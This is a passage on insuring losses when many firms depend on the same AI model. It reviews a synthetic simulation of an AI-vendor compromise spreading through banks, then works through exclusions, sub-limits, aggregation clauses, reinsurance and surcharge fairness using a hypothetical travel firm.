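The most detailed recent attempt to simulate a shared AI failure is a September 2026 study of banks. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, starts with an attacker compromising one AI vendor. The compromise can spread to other vendors and disrupt the banks that use them. Badly disrupted banks then pass losses to other banks through the money they owe one another, and some default. Every number behind the simulation is synthetic or assumed, including these:

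| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Size of the system | 60 vendors and 220 banks |
| Daily chance that a compromised vendor infects another vendor with a bank in common | 10% |
| Daily chance that a compromised vendor recovers | 18% |
| Damage each time a vendor disrupts a bank | 10 to 35 points on a 100-point scale |
| Damage at which a bank starts passing on losses | 40 points |
| Share of an interbank debt at risk | 55% |

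An attack that starts at one of the most critical vendors disrupts 128 banks at its peak and causes about eight to default, with an average loss of $1.6 trillion. If vendors take twice as long to patch, the loss rises to $2.3 trillion. An attack that starts at ten minor vendors disrupts only about 27 banks and causes almost no loss.

Leytes warns against reading any of these numbers as a forecast for a real institution. The assumption about how the compromise spreads is especially doubtful. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks spread through shared code and login systems, not just through shared customers. A typical vendor in the simulation shares a bank with 41 others and, if compromised, has a 10% chance each day of infecting each of them, so it would infect about 23 before it recovered (41 × 0.10 ÷ 0.18). If the daily chance were 0.1%, it would infect about 0.2 on average, and most attacks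 would stop at the first vendor.

An insurer therefore shouldn't take a loss figure from this study. It could use the method, though, by replacing the invented links with its policyholders' real links to suppliers and testing which assumptions change the estimated loss most. It would also have to apply its own limits and exclusions, because the simulation estimates losses to the banking system, not insured losses.

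### Limiting the loss or paying for it

Insurers can reduce a loss that hits many policyholders at once, transfer it to others, or charge policyholders for the capital needed to survive it. The next table shows how the main options apply to the $400 million failure.

| Option | What the insurer pays | What each of the 400 firms receives |
|---|---:|---:|
| No special terms | $400 million | $1 million, if the insurer can pay |
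| Exclusion for model failures | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100,000 sub-limit for model failures | $40 million | $100,000 |
| $100 million cap across all policies | $100 million | $250,000 |
| Reinsurance for losses above $50 million | $50 million | $1 million |
| Dependency loading alone | $400 million | $1 million |

An exclusion protects the insurer best, but it removes half of what these firms wanted to insure, and the insurer may struggle to prove that the model caused the loss.

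A sub-limit is easier to manage because the insurer can calculate its worst case without knowing how likely the failure is, by multiplying the sub-limit by the number of policies. Munich Re does something similar with aiSure. Leung and colleagues note that the insurer limits each performance guarantee and collects regular reports, which could reveal early that many customers' models were getting worse at the same time.

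A cap across all policies gives the insurer the same certainty, but nobody knows how much Fernhill or any other firm will receive until the insurer has counted everyone's claims, which could take years.

An aggregation clause determines when several losses count as one. Suppose a single fault makes Fernhill's agent misquote fares for 30 airlines, and each claims $100,000. Fernhill's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit for each loss. If the claims count as 30 losses, Fernhill pays 30 deductibles and the insurer pays the other $1.5 million. If they count as one loss, the insurer pays only $500,000. With a limit of $5 million per loss, the insurer would instead pay more if the claims counted as one loss, because Fernhill would pay only one deductible and the insurer would pay the remaining $2.95 million.

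Billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues point out that courts often look at whether losses were close in time and place, which doesn't work well for software. They suggest defining in the policy what connects AI losses, for example whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as one loss. Such a clause determines how much one policyholder receives, but it doesn't cap the insurer's total payout across 400 policyholders.

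The definition of an event also matters in reinsurance. In the table, the reinsurer pays $350 million because the model's failure counts as one event. If the contract treated it as 400 events of $1 million each, none would reach the $50 million at which the reinsurer starts to pay, and it would pay nothing. The insurer needs the reinsurance contract to define an event clearly, such as all losses that begin with the same fault in the same model version.

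Reinsurance can make the risk cheaper to carry. Suppose a reinsurer covers five unrelated disasters, such as a hurricane, an earthquake and this model's failure, each costing $400 million once in 200 years. The chance of two in the same year is about one in 4,000, so $400 million of capital could support all five, or about $80 million for each.

This stops working if the reinsurer sells the same protection to ten insurers whose customers all use the same model. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the broker's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and that these losses are hard to model with existing methods.

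A dependency loading charges the firms that create the need for extra capital, but it doesn't reduce the loss. Dividing the cost of that capital among the 400 firms would raise each premium by about $95,000, to roughly $106,000. No sensible firm would pay that to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the capital cost only a fifth as much because a reinsurer also used it to cover other disasters, each premium would be about $30,000. That is still nearly three times the $10,900 price for independent losses, so the accumulation factor of 1.2 in Fernhill's earlier premium looks far too low for this portfolio.

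The most workable approach is probably to combine a sub-limit low enough that the insurer can find reinsurance with a premium loading that pays for the reinsurance. Firms that need more protection could pay for a higher sub-limit.

### Whether a surcharge is fair to a firm with no alternative

Suppose Fernhill's largest airline customer has approved only one model, the same one the other 399 firms use. Fernhill could reasonably object to paying a surcharge that it can't avoid by changing supplier. The surcharge also wouldn't make the model safer, because Fernhill doesn't control the provider.

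But someone has to pay for the capital. If the insurer spread the cost evenly, the 600 firms that don't use the model would each pay $49,000 instead of $10,900. Many would leave, and the portfolio would become even more concentrated. Charging Fernhill more is fairer than charging firms that don't contribute to the risk.

The surcharge should depend on the insurer's portfolio as well as on Fernhill's supplier. If an insurer has only ten policies that rely on the model, a failure of the model would cost it $10 million, which is little worse than an ordinary bad year. That insurer could charge Fernhill almost nothing extra. So even if Fernhill can't change models, it may be able to change insurers, which would spread the risk more widely. Switching helps less if every insurer already has hundreds of customers on the same few models.

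Fernhill should also be able to earn a discount while keeping its supplier. It could show in a drill that its agent stops issuing refunds when the model fails and that staff can handle urgent requests by hand. If these safeguards cut its loss in a model failure from $1 million to $200,000, the surcharge should fall by about 80%. Fernhill could also accept a low sub-limit for model failures in return for no surcharge.

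Insurers should be careful not to push firms towards worse models. Suppose Fernhill could switch to an obscure model with a 1.5% yearly chance of failure instead of 0.5%. Its expected loss would double from $10,000 to $20,000, but it would avoid a $19,000 surcharge. The switch would save Fernhill about $9,000 a year and make the insurer's portfolio less concentrated, but Fernhill's customers would face twice as many failures.
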